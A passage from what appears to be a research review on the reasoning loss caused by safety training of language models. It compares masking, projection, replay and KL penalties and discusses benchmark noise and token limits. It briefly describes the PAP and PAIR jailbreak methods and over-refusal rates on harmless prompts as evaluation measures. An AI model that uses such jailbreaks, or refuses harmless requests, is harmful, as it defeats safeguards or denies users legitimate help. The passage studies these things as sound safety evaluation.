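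A fair comparison also counts the time spent scoring weights. Scoring 1,000 traces of 8,000 tokens means processing 8 million tokens, while five epochs of safety training on 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens means processing 0.5 million. Scoring could therefore take about 16 times as long as the safety training. A team can reuse the scores for other runs from the same starting model, so it makes sense to report the total time both with and without scoring.

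Every method should use the same safety examples and safety loss. Replay shouldn't reduce the amount of safety training, so a 10% replay share means adding 111 traces to 1,000 safety examples instead of replacing 100 of them.

### A random mask of the same size

A Fisher mask may preserve reasoning only because it leaves fewer weights to train. Researchers can test this by comparing it with a random mask that freezes the same number of weights. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) sets out a test that compares a chosen mask, a random mask of the same size and no mask, with everything else held fixed.

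It is best to match the number of frozen weights in each layer, because important weights may cluster in a few layers. Yu and colleagues did this for their refusal circuits by drawing the same number of random rows from each weight matrix.

If the diagonal Fisher approximation is accurate, the Fisher mask should easily outperform a random mask. In the earlier three-weight example, freezing the most important weight cut the estimated drift from 0.505 to 0.005. Freezing one of the three weights at random would leave an average drift of 0.337.

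Published results are mixed. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in a row with LoRA, updating only 10% of the entries in the B matrices. They selected these entries using either a gradient mask, which picked out those with the largest gradients on general instructions, or a random mask of the same size. By the end, loss on the earlier tasks had risen by 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random one. The random mask led to less forgetting with all seven seeds.

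The random mask also learned each task less well at first, which could explain part of its advantage but probably not all of it, because it still ended with a lower loss on the earlier tasks with six of the seven seeds. This result isn't evidence against RPSA. The gradient mask trained the weights with the largest gradients, while RPSA freezes those with the highest Fisher scores, so the result may even support protecting them.

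Sun, Zhou and colleagues also point out that it is easy to make an unfair comparison between a random mask and a mask based on initial LoRA gradients. LoRA starts with B = 0, and the gradient for A is proportional to Bᵀ multiplied by the gradient for the full weight matrix. The gradient for A therefore starts at zero, and the gradient-based mask chooses only from B. A random mask that draws from both A and B would differ in which matrices it trains, as well as in how it chooses the entries.

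In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a random mask prevented almost as much forgetting as a chosen one, but it interfered more with learning. Freezing a random 96.6% of the output embedding, the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for each token, removed 66.4% of forgetting. Freezing the same share, chosen by how often tokens appeared in the training data, removed 68.2%. The random mask reduced learning of the new task by 4.4%, compared with 0.2% for the chosen one. By contrast, in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), which removes unsafe behaviour using a mask based partly on Fisher information, a random mask did poorly on every measure.

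A random mask is only one of many possible masks, so researchers should draw a new one for each seed. They may need a lot of seeds. When Sun, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on medical and legal questions, the difference in forgetting between the two masks ranged from −7.0 to +6.0 points across seven seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.9 to +4.8 for the average. With that much variation, it would take about 70 seeds to narrow the interval to ±1 point, although larger tests would reduce the number. The one-point lead in the invented example would mean very little with three seeds.

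### Testing more than direct requests

A safety score should cover direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared R1-7B after training on three datasets, and its average reasoning scores were almost equal, between 58.3% and 58.9%. Their own dataset used traces from DeepSeek-R1, which was instructed to refuse firmly and not look for ways to comply. Of the jailbreak methods, PAP rewrites harmful requests to be more persuasive, while PAIR uses another model to revise a request after each failed attempt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

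| Safety data | Direct requests | PAP | PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 64 | 66 | 0.8 |
| STAR-1 | 0 | 14 | 42 | 34.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 36.0 |
| Their own | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 |

STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 would tie for first if the comparison used only direct requests. STAR-1 did much worse against PAIR, and both made the model refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. The last column somewhat favours the third dataset, because its 100 harmless training examples also came from XSTest, though none were prompts used for testing.

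Testing only direct requests can also miss a problem that exists before training starts. The original Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to only 4% of direct requests, but the PAIR jailbreak attack succeeded 92% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested only direct requests, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because they think these usually call for other defences, such as filters.

If the three kinds of test are averaged, a model that refuses everything can score higher than a more useful one. It would score 100% on direct requests, 100% on jailbreaks and 0% on harmless prompts, for an average of 67%, while a more useful model with scores of 80%, 40% and 75% would average 65%. A better method is to set a limit on over-refusal, such as 10% of harmless prompts, and discard any run that exceeds it. Researchers can then match the remaining runs on direct requests and jailbreaks separately.

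### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several choices, so it can show whether a remedy still helps when others are in place. For the safety tax, the choices would be:

- **Protection:** none, a random mask, a Fisher mask, projection or LoRA
- **Safety data:** bare refusals or traces that the model wrote itself
- **Replay:** none or 10% of examples
- **KL penalty on reasoning traces:** β of zero and three positive values

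The first three give 20 combinations, and the values of β raise this to 80. Trying four learning rates for each would take 320 runs with one seed. At ten minutes per run, that is about 53 hours on eight GPUs, not counting scoring, longer traces and evaluation. Researchers could then repeat the runs near the Pareto frontiers with more seeds. LoRA usually needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the four rates shouldn't be the same for every method.

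Each of these contrasts, made at matched safety, answers a different question:

| Contrast | Question |
|---|---|
| Random mask and no protection | Does training fewer weights help by itself? |
| Fisher mask and random mask | Does it matter which weights the mask freezes? |
| Projection and Fisher mask | Is it better to restrict directions than single weights? |
| LoRA and Fisher mask | Can a low-rank update do as well without reasoning data? |
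| Fisher mask without replay, and replay without protection | Which use of the same traces preserves more reasoning? |

For a developer, the most important comparison is between training with and without parameter protection when both runs already use self-written traces, 10% replay and a well-chosen β. The invented example below shows reasoning accuracy in percent for equally safe models that all scored 60% before safety training.

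| Other remedies | No protection | Fisher mask |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusals, no replay | 40 | 52 |
| Self-written traces, 10% replay | 57 | 57.5 |

The Fisher mask adds 12 points in the first row and half a point in the second. Reporting the average benefit of 6.25 points would be misleading, because a developer who can use the simpler remedies would gain almost nothing from the mask. If the mask added several points in the second row, that would be good evidence that protection prevents damage that the simpler remedies do not.

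Most of the extra seeds should go to the second row, where the difference is likely to be smallest. It also helps to decide in advance how large a gain would make protection worthwhile. Sun, Zhou and colleagues similarly set a four-point margin before comparing accuracy. Their confidence interval extended past that margin, so they couldn't rule out that the random mask was worse by more than four points.

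## Which benchmarks reveal lost reasoning

Even a carefully matched comparison can miss a loss of reasoning if the test is too easy or has too few problems. The common tests differ widely in difficulty and size.

### What each test involves

MMLU and ARC-Challenge (ARC-C) are multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-C covers school science. Models can often answer these questions from memory in a sentence or two, so neither is a good test of long reasoning. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, requires more reasoning but still depends heavily on knowledge.

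GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight arithmetic steps. MATH500 contains harder competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing scores about 25%, and experts with PhDs score about 70%.

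LiveCodeBench scores a model's programs by running them against test cases. Its problems come from programming contests and have release dates, so researchers can choose ones newer than a model's training data.

In *S-GRPO*, Dai, Yang and Si (2025) measured how much four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters write on these tests. The table gives the range of the four models' averages.

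| Test | Problems | Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,800–2,400 | 92–96 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 3,800–5,600 | 86–95 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6,000–15,400 | 50–59 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 11,100–15,300 | 55–75 |

LiveCodeBench was not measured, but its harder problems also tend to need long traces. Unfortunately, the tests in the table with the longest answers also have the fewest problems.

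### Why long problems can show more damage

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. It will solve about 90% of 100-step problems and 37% of 1,000-step problems. If safety training doubles the error rate to 0.2% per step, those figures fall to 82% and 14%. Accuracy on ten-step problems falls only from 99% to 98%.

But problems can also be too long to reveal lost reasoning. At 5,000 steps, the original model would solve fewer than 1% of the problems, so its accuracy could barely fall. With n steps and an error rate of ε per step, accuracy is about e^(−nε). A small rise in ε lowers accuracy by about n × e^(−nε) times the rise, and this drop is largest when n = 1/ε. Accuracy therefore falls by the most percentage points on a test where the model starts at about 37%.

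Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so length may matter less than this calculation suggests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that longer answers were more often wrong, even when the model finished them. But harder problems also need longer answers, so this doesn't show that length itself causes errors. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), a chat model made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 when its prompt led to reasoning of intermediate length.

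The Safety Tax results fit the basic prediction. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B lost 25% of its correct answers on AIME24, 12% on GPQA and 5% on MATH500. However, wrong answers increased most on MATH500, where they rose by half, from 8.4% to 12.6%, compared with about a sixth on the other two tests. These results are consistent with SafeChain doing similar damage to each step, with more correct answers lost when there are more steps. They don't show that it did more damage to each step of a long solution.

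### How little 30 problems can show

The AIME24 loss was only three problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a single run at 40% on 30 problems, this is about 9 points. For the difference between two models' scores, the simplest formula is

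SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models are equally good, their scores will differ by more than about two of these standard errors only 5% of the time. Applying the formula to the SafeChain results of Huang and colleagues gives:

| Test | Loss (points) | Relative loss | SE of difference (points) | Loss divided by SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 10.0 | 25% | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 7.1 | 12% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
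| MATH500 | 4.2 | 5% | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The evidence is strongest for the smallest relative loss. DirectRefusal does much clearer damage, with scores falling by 2.4 standard errors on AIME24 and by more than 16 on MATH500.

If safety training raises the error rate per reasoning step by 20%, a model that starts at 90% accuracy falls by 1.9 points and one that starts at 40% falls by 6.7. The second loss is 3.6 times as large, but the standard error for 30 problems at 40% accuracy is 6.7 times as large as for 500 problems at 90%. A benchmark of AIME difficulty would need about 100 problems to detect the damage as reliably as MATH500 does.

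AIME scores vary widely between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran R1-7B ten times on AIME24 and got an average of 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. With that much variation, two single runs would differ by nine points or more about a third of the time.

Benchmark scores also depend on the computing setup. Moving R1-7B to a different computing cluster changed its AIME24 score by up to 6 points, and changing the evaluation software moved s1.1-7B from 22.2% to 17.7%. Researchers should therefore test the original model themselves instead of copying its score from another paper. Many published error bars are also too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

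### Pairing, repeated answers and more problems

The simple formula for a difference is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out if researchers subtract the scores question by question. The paired formula is

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. A model before and after safety training should have a fairly high correlation, so pairing should help.

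Pairing also shows how many answers changed in each direction. A ten-point loss on AIME24 could mean that the model lost three problems and gained none, or that it lost six and gained three. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, and nine changes would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time, so neither result is strong evidence of damage. With so few problems, it is better to count changes than to use standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends converting standard errors to confidence intervals only for tests with more than about 100 questions.

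Researchers can reduce the noise further by sampling several answers to each problem and averaging them. With K answers per problem from each model, the paired standard error becomes

SE of difference = √((V_q + V_a/K)/n)

V_a is the variance from randomness in the two models' answers. V_q is the variance across problems in the true effect of training. Sampling more answers to each problem shrinks only V_a.

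For example, suppose the true effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, so V_q is 0.04. Let V_a be 1/3, the value Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty gives for two models.

| Problems | Answers per problem | SE of difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 64 | 3.9 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 3.7 |
| 120 | 8 | 2.6 |

The error in the last row is smaller than 30 problems could give with any number of answers, and the last row takes half as many answers as the third. Sampling 64 answers per problem measures precisely how training affected those 30 problems, but not whether the effect would be the same on 30 others, which may include more geometry or less probability.

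Repeated answers still help detect smaller differences between models. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 questions. A difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing results by question or averaging repeated answers, 8 points with either method, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can give different results.

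*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that combining tests makes scores vary less between runs. It evaluated Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds, using eight answers per problem. The model's score on HMMT25, a 2025 competition run by Harvard and MIT students, ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%. Its average over HMMT25 and three years of AIME, 120 problems in all, ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

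Results also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings but different seeds. The results varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training method. Repeated training runs are therefore needed to show that one method is worse than another, because better testing can only show that one trained model is worse than another.

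### Token limits

A model that reaches its token limit before giving an answer scores zero on that problem, however good its reasoning was. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer combined in their rewriting experiments. The four models in *S-GRPO* each used more than twice that many tokens per AIME24 problem on average.

The starting model, s1.1-7B, scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was built from, scored 57.4%. Training on reasoning traces is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge. Either s1.1-7B often ran out of tokens, or the scoring software often failed to recognise its answers.

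MATH500 is a useful check because Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same two models on it with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Limit of 5,000 | Limit of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.2 | 77.1 |

The shorter limit evidently had very little effect on s1.1-7B's MATH500 score. The chat model normally writes short solutions, so truncation is unlikely to explain its 58-point gap. I think a problem with the answer format is much more likely. The same problem could have affected s1.1-7B on MMLU-Pro, although these scores can't rule out truncation on that test.

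Some of the trained models did worse on MMLU-Pro than random guessing, which would score at least 10%. The model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%, and the one trained on rewritten STAR-1 data scored 7.6%. These models must often have given no answer that the software could read, whether because of truncation, formatting or refusals, so their MMLU-Pro scores are poor measures of lost reasoning.

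Truncation is a better explanation for the AIME24 results. Xie and colleagues measured 26.7% for s1.1-32B before safety training, compared with 40.0% in the original Safety Tax experiment. The two papers' GPQA and MATH500 scores were within two points. A short output limit would lower scores most on AIME24, which has the longest answers. But the AIME24 gap is only four problems, so it could also be noise.

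s1.1-32B scored 20.0% on AIME24 whether it was trained on the original or the rewritten DirectRefusal data. On GSM8K, it scored 30 points higher with the rewritten data. A hard test with a tight limit can therefore hide a difference that is obvious on an easy one.

A limit on output length can also favour methods that shorten thinking. Suppose the original model can solve 60% of the problems, but a third of its correct solutions run past the limit, so it scores 40%. A safety-trained model can solve only 55%, but it writes less and only a tenth of its correct solutions run past the limit, so it scores 49.5%. Safety training would appear to improve reasoning by 9.5 points even though it made reasoning worse.

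Training can easily change the length of a model's answers. Dai and colleagues rewarded R1-7B for reaching correct answers early, which cut its average AIME24 answer from 13,232 tokens to 7,377 without lowering accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) evaluates models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which falls between those two averages.

The limit should be high enough that the original model rarely reaches it. A simple check is to double the limit and test both models again. If the gap between them changes by more than the noise, the original limit was too low.

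### What to record besides accuracy

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, so it helps to report several other measures on the reasoning problems:

- **Refusals:** how often the model declines a harmless problem. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw this on coding questions after full fine-tuning.
- **Empty thinking:** how often the trace is missing or consists only of a stock sentence.
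- **Unfinished answers:** how often the model reaches the token limit.
- **Unreadable answers:** how often the model finishes but the scoring software finds no answer.
- **Trace length:** the median number of tokens, measured on the same problems before and after training.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems. After safety training, it refuses 10% of them, fails to finish 10% of the rest and solves 80% of those it finishes. Its overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. Adding harmless requests to the safety data might recover much of this loss, while protecting the weights used for mathematics might do little. However, the trained model's 80% accuracy on finished problems probably overstates its reasoning ability, because the problems it doesn't finish are likely to be the hardest.

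Unreadable answers can be common. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which trained models to reason in Greek, one version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS wrote proper reasoning traces but left out the requested answer line 70% of the time. Extra training on the format cut this to 26%.

Trace length is useful partly because it can be less noisy than accuracy. In the experiment with three training seeds, the average trace stayed between 132 and 152 words. Trace length can also help identify the cause of the safety tax. If traces on AIME problems shrank from 13,000 tokens to a few hundred after safety training, that would support the idea that short refusals teach the model to think briefly. If accuracy fell while the traces stayed as long as before, another cause would be more likely.

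The *S-GRPO* results show that a shorter trace doesn't in itself mean lost reasoning. Average length can even rise when a model gets worse, because wrong answers tend to be longer. It is best to report length separately for correct and incorrect answers.

### Old tests in new safety papers

Safety papers still commonly use AIME24 to test long reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues used it for SAVeR² in 2026, along with MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. All their AIME24 scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered each problem once. The original R1-7B solved 17 of the 30 problems, and the versions trained with seven safety methods solved between 14 and 17. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

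Other papers from 2026 test long reasoning even less. Xie and colleagues used AIME24 only for their 32-billion-parameter model. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason more about safety when a request is more complex. Its only reasoning test is MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 63.0% to 60.3%. If the evaluation used all 12,032 questions, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.6 points, so the loss is probably real. But MMLU-Pro can't show whether the model lost much more on problems that need long reasoning traces.

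Many reasoning models already solve nearly all of the problems in GSM8K and MATH500. These benchmarks can still reveal severe damage, as MATH500 did with DirectRefusal, but a model may lose some skill and still solve most of the easy problems. Small models are also getting better at AIME. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, OLMo-3-7B-Think scored about 70% on AIME 2024 and 2026 but about 45% on HMMT25.

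Older tests may also be contaminated, meaning their problems or solutions appeared in a model's training data. The AIME24 problems have been online since early 2024. A lower score on AIME25 doesn't prove contamination, because the exams vary in difficulty. The Phi-4-reasoning report found that most models also did much worse on the 1994 exam, which had been public for decades.

Comparing gains is more informative. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. It scored ten points higher than its base model on AIME24 and one point lower on AIME25. This suggests its developers fitted their method to the older exam, although the results are noisy.

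Contamination could bias estimates of the safety tax in either direction. An old test will understate the loss of reasoning if memorised answers survive safety training better than reasoning does, and overstate it if training disrupts the memorised answers first. Newer problems reduce this risk, but AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT25 together contain only 90 problems, so for now they work better alongside MATH500 than as a replacement for it.

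## What the direct comparisons found

Few studies have directly compared parameter protection with a remedy that needs less compute. The two largest comparisons tested OGPSA and NSPO on chat models, so their results may not apply to long reasoning. The evidence from reasoning models comes from smaller experiments.

### OGPSA against data mixing, LoRA and merging

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They used SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO. For each method, they compared ordinary training with four remedies: OGPSA's gradient projection, LoRA, merging and data mixing. Merging averages the weights from before and after safety training. Data mixing added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat prompts with rated answers.

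The table shows the average over four safety tests, then the average over six general tests, in percent. Higher is better for both.

| Training | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, SFT then DPO | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 / 56.9 | 55.8 / 56.9 | 62.7 / 49.3 | 62.7 / 49.3 |
| Ordinary | 85.4 / 53.7 | 88.4 / 51.8 | 79.8 / 47.0 | 79.7 / 43.1 |
| Merging | 73.6 / 55.5 | 77.6 / 54.5 | 69.9 / 48.7 | 72.7 / 48.2 |
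| LoRA | 88.1 / 52.5 | 89.2 / 42.9 | 77.7 / 45.6 | 80.1 / 32.8 |
| Data mixing | 68.4 / 52.0 | 73.7 / 54.1 | 65.2 / 46.5 | 69.2 / 48.0 |
| OGPSA | 83.1 / 55.7 | 87.8 / 55.0 | 80.1 / 48.7 | 80.0 / 47.9 |

OGPSA has the best overall trade-off between safety and general performance. Merging is a useful baseline because it needs no extra training. On Qwen after SFT, interpolating linearly between the ordinary and merged models gives a general score of 54.0% at OGPSA's level of safety, 1.7 points below OGPSA. After SFT and DPO, OGPSA's lead is about three points. On Llama, OGPSA is slightly safer than ordinary training in both columns, and its general scores are about two and five points higher, respectively.

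The paper's summary measure, the average percentage change across tests, exaggerates this lead. On Llama after SFT and DPO, the average was 19.7% for ordinary training and 33.0% for OGPSA. The difference comes entirely from SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, and without it ordinary training would score higher on this measure. The original model got 1.9% of SimpleQA right. Ordinary training lowered this to 0.3% and OGPSA raised it to 3.3%. This gap is only three points, but it enters the average as 158% because the measure divides each change by the starting score.

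The differences between the methods are also small enough for noise to matter. OGPSA's score on HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, is 90.0% after SFT in the main table but 87.1% in the ablation tables. Ordinary SFT scored 88.3%, so it is unclear which method did better.

A bigger problem is that the safety average includes no harmless prompts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest and counted refusals as successes. A method that made the model refuse more often, even on harmless prompts, would therefore look safer.

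### Why data mixing did so badly

SFT with data mixing left both models less safe and worse on the general tests than ordinary SFT did. Qwen's GPQA score fell from 34.2% to 23.6%, about the level of random guessing, while ordinary SFT left it unchanged. The added examples evidently did some harm themselves. One likely reason is that other models wrote UltraFeedback's answers. Marek and colleagues also found that replaying another model's text could increase forgetting.

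The share of general data was also large. The mixture had equal numbers of safety and general examples, but the general ones were much longer and made up about 84% of the tokens. If the training code averaged the loss over tokens, this corresponds to a λ of about 5.3. A 10% share might have preserved more safety, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues report only this mixture.

With DPO alone, mixing almost cancelled the gains from safety training. Qwen's score on StrongREJECT, measured here with two jailbreak methods, rose from 44.8% to only 46.9%, compared with 63.6% after ordinary DPO. Llama's rose from 56.6% to 57.3%, compared with 97.7%. In UltraFeedback's pairs, the preferred answer is the one with the higher rating, usually the more helpful one, so training on them may have taught the models to answer requests that they learned to refuse from the safety pairs.

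OGPSA also had access to data that the mixing run did not. It used 200 examples from UltraFeedback and 200 from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and made-up answers. The ablations on Qwen after SFT show how much each set contributed:

| Training | General data | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| Data mixing | 10,000 UltraFeedback | 70.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
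| OGPSA | 200 UltraFeedback | 91.6 | 1.2 | 73.4 | 58.0 |
| OGPSA | 200 HaluEval | 86.1 | 3.7 | 73.1 | 62.9 |
| OGPSA | 200 of each | 87.4 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

With UltraFeedback alone, OGPSA did only slightly better than ordinary training. Most of its gains on SimpleQA and the instruction-following test IFEval came from HaluEval, which the mixing run never used. OGPSA still made better use of UltraFeedback than mixing did, except on SimpleQA. A fair test would have replayed the HaluEval examples in the mixing run too, preferably with answers written by the model itself.

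The experiment therefore shows that OGPSA works better than mixing in a single, large amount of another model's chat answers. It provides very little evidence about replaying reasoning traces, because the mixture contained none.

The mathematics tests compare OGPSA only with ordinary training, so they don't fill this gap. With its usual reference data, OGPSA raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 8.8% to 9.2% after SFT and from 12.0% to 12.4% after DPO. On AIME 2025, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points after SFT and lowered it by 0.6 points after DPO. These scores are all consistent with the model answering each of 30 problems 17 times. If so, each gain is two more correct answers out of 510.

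### What the other baselines add

LoRA looks like the worst remedy in the main table, perhaps largely because its learning rate was much higher. After SFT, Qwen with LoRA was safer than the fully fine-tuned model and about one point worse on the general tests, possibly just because it had trained further. Scores collapsed once DPO followed SFT. Llama's GPQA score fell to 10.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have refused or given unreadable answers. LoRA did far better on the reasoning models that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained.

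Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tested two more elaborate baselines on Qwen with SFT. One of them, GPM, the older projection method from continual learning, scored 83.6% on safety and 54.5% on the general tests. These scores are close to OGPSA's 83.1% and 55.7%, so much of OGPSA's benefit may come from projection in general rather than from its particular choice of directions.

The other baseline was STAIR, which teaches a model to reason about safety and used 20,000 mixed examples. The resulting model scored only 73.3% on safety and 44.1% on the general tests. Its IFEval score fell from 64.3% to 27.0%, perhaps because the reasoning format violated instructions about how to write the answer. A chat model has no separate trace for such reasoning, so this result is weak evidence against training reasoning models on safety data with traces.

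### NSPO against a KL penalty

In the ablation by Niu and colleagues, training with GRPO and a KL penalty produced a much less safe model than training with NSPO, though both methods kept most of the model's general ability. They chart these results without giving exact scores, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

The study tried only one value of β, so it shows only one point on the trade-off between safety and general ability. A weaker penalty might have come closer to NSPO. The formula for the best penalised model also suggests that even a β of 0.1, the larger of the two values in the paper, allows almost perfect refusal. The penalised model may therefore have been less safe because it learned more slowly, in which case longer training would have helped.

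It also matters which prompts the KL penalty is applied to. Standard GRPO applies it to the safety prompts, whereas NSPO chose its protected directions from 1,000 general examples. A fairer comparison would apply the KL penalty to those same examples. The ablation doesn't test this, so it shows that projection beats a KL penalty on safety prompts, but not that it beats KL penalties in general.

Projection has a clear advantage in speed. The table shows the time per training step and the peak memory per model.

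| Method | Llama3-8B, seconds | Qwen2.5-7B, seconds | Llama3-8B, GB | Qwen2.5-7B, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL | 81 | 94 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| GRPO with KL | 108 | 129 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| NSPO | 85 | 102 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

The KL penalty made each step about a third longer, because the reference model also has to process every response. Projection made steps 5% longer on Llama and 8% longer on Qwen, and also required decomposing the matrices once. The KL penalty was therefore slower in this setting, but it is simpler to implement and needs no general examples.

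### NSPO against BFPO and DPO-Mix

Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with eight existing safety methods, two of which use data mixing. DPO-Mix runs DPO on an equal mixture of safety and helpfulness preferences. BFPO (bi-factorial preference optimisation) trains on a mixture of safety and general data and combines both goals in one loss.

BFPO's loss sets a target for how far the model should shift towards the more helpful response in each pair. Before an offset and a scaling factor, the target is:

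- 1.5 if the more helpful response is safe and the other is unsafe
- 1 if both are safe
- 0 if both are unsafe
- −0.5 if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe

In the last case, the model learns to prefer the less helpful response. As in DPO, the loss measures the shift relative to a reference model, and the fixed target discourages the model from shifting further than necessary.

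The table shows harmful answers and general scores in percent, each averaged over seven tests, and separate scores for two of the mathematics tests. OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, is the hardest of the general tests.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | General average | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 7.7 | 43.6 | 75.4 | 5.7 |
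| | DPO-Mix | 8.8 | 39.4 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| | BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 78.3 | 5.5 |
| | NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 76.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 10.7 | 58.9 | 81.7 | 37.8 |
| | DPO-Mix | 11.9 | 58.9 | 81.4 | 38.5 |
| | BFPO | 8.0 | 59.1 | 83.9 | 36.4 |
| | NSPO | 3.2 | 59.1 | 82.0 | 39.0 |

NSPO was clearly the safer method, but BFPO was slightly better at preserving general ability. On Llama, BFPO scored higher than NSPO on six of the seven general tests, with a four-point lead on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions. On Qwen, BFPO scored higher on four of the seven and the averages were equal, though NSPO led by 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. So mixing in general data can preserve general ability about as well as projection does, at least in chat models.

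We can't conclude that BFPO would keep this advantage if it were trained to the same level of safety. The methods closest to NSPO on safety lost much more general ability. On Llama, DPO with only safety preferences gave 4.3% harmful answers and averaged 38.9% on general ability. On Qwen, the closest was W-DOOR, which trains on safe responses while lowering the probability of harmful ones. It gave 3.8% harmful answers and averaged 42.5% on general ability.

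Both models gave more harmful answers after DPO-Mix than before, so it is hardly a useful baseline for measuring how much preserving general ability reduces safety. On Qwen, even DPO with only safety preferences raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.7% to 11.3%.

The comparison also changes several things at once. NSPO samples new responses from the model and gets its reward from Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, while BFPO and DPO learn from fixed pairs of responses. NSPO's safety lead may therefore come partly from reinforcement learning rather than projection. NSPO also used less data, about 11,000 training examples or 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, while the other methods used the full dataset. This probably didn't favour NSPO, since it gained almost nothing from the remaining 60%. But the other methods mostly ran with the default settings from their own code, which their developers may have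 chosen for other models.

A cleaner experiment would keep GRPO and the reward fixed and compare projection with replay of the same 1,000 general examples. It should also use longer outputs, since NSPO's 512-token limit leaves no room for long reasoning.

### Rewritten data with restricted updates

Xie and colleagues ran the closest thing to a factorial experiment on reasoning models. They trained s1.1-7B on original and rewritten versions of DirectRefusal, using full fine-tuning and QLoRA for each. The table shows average reasoning accuracy followed by average safety, in percent. Before training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

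| Data | Full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 / 99.5 | 58.0 / 38.3 |
| Rewritten | 48.7 / 96.3 | 59.2 / 98.7 |

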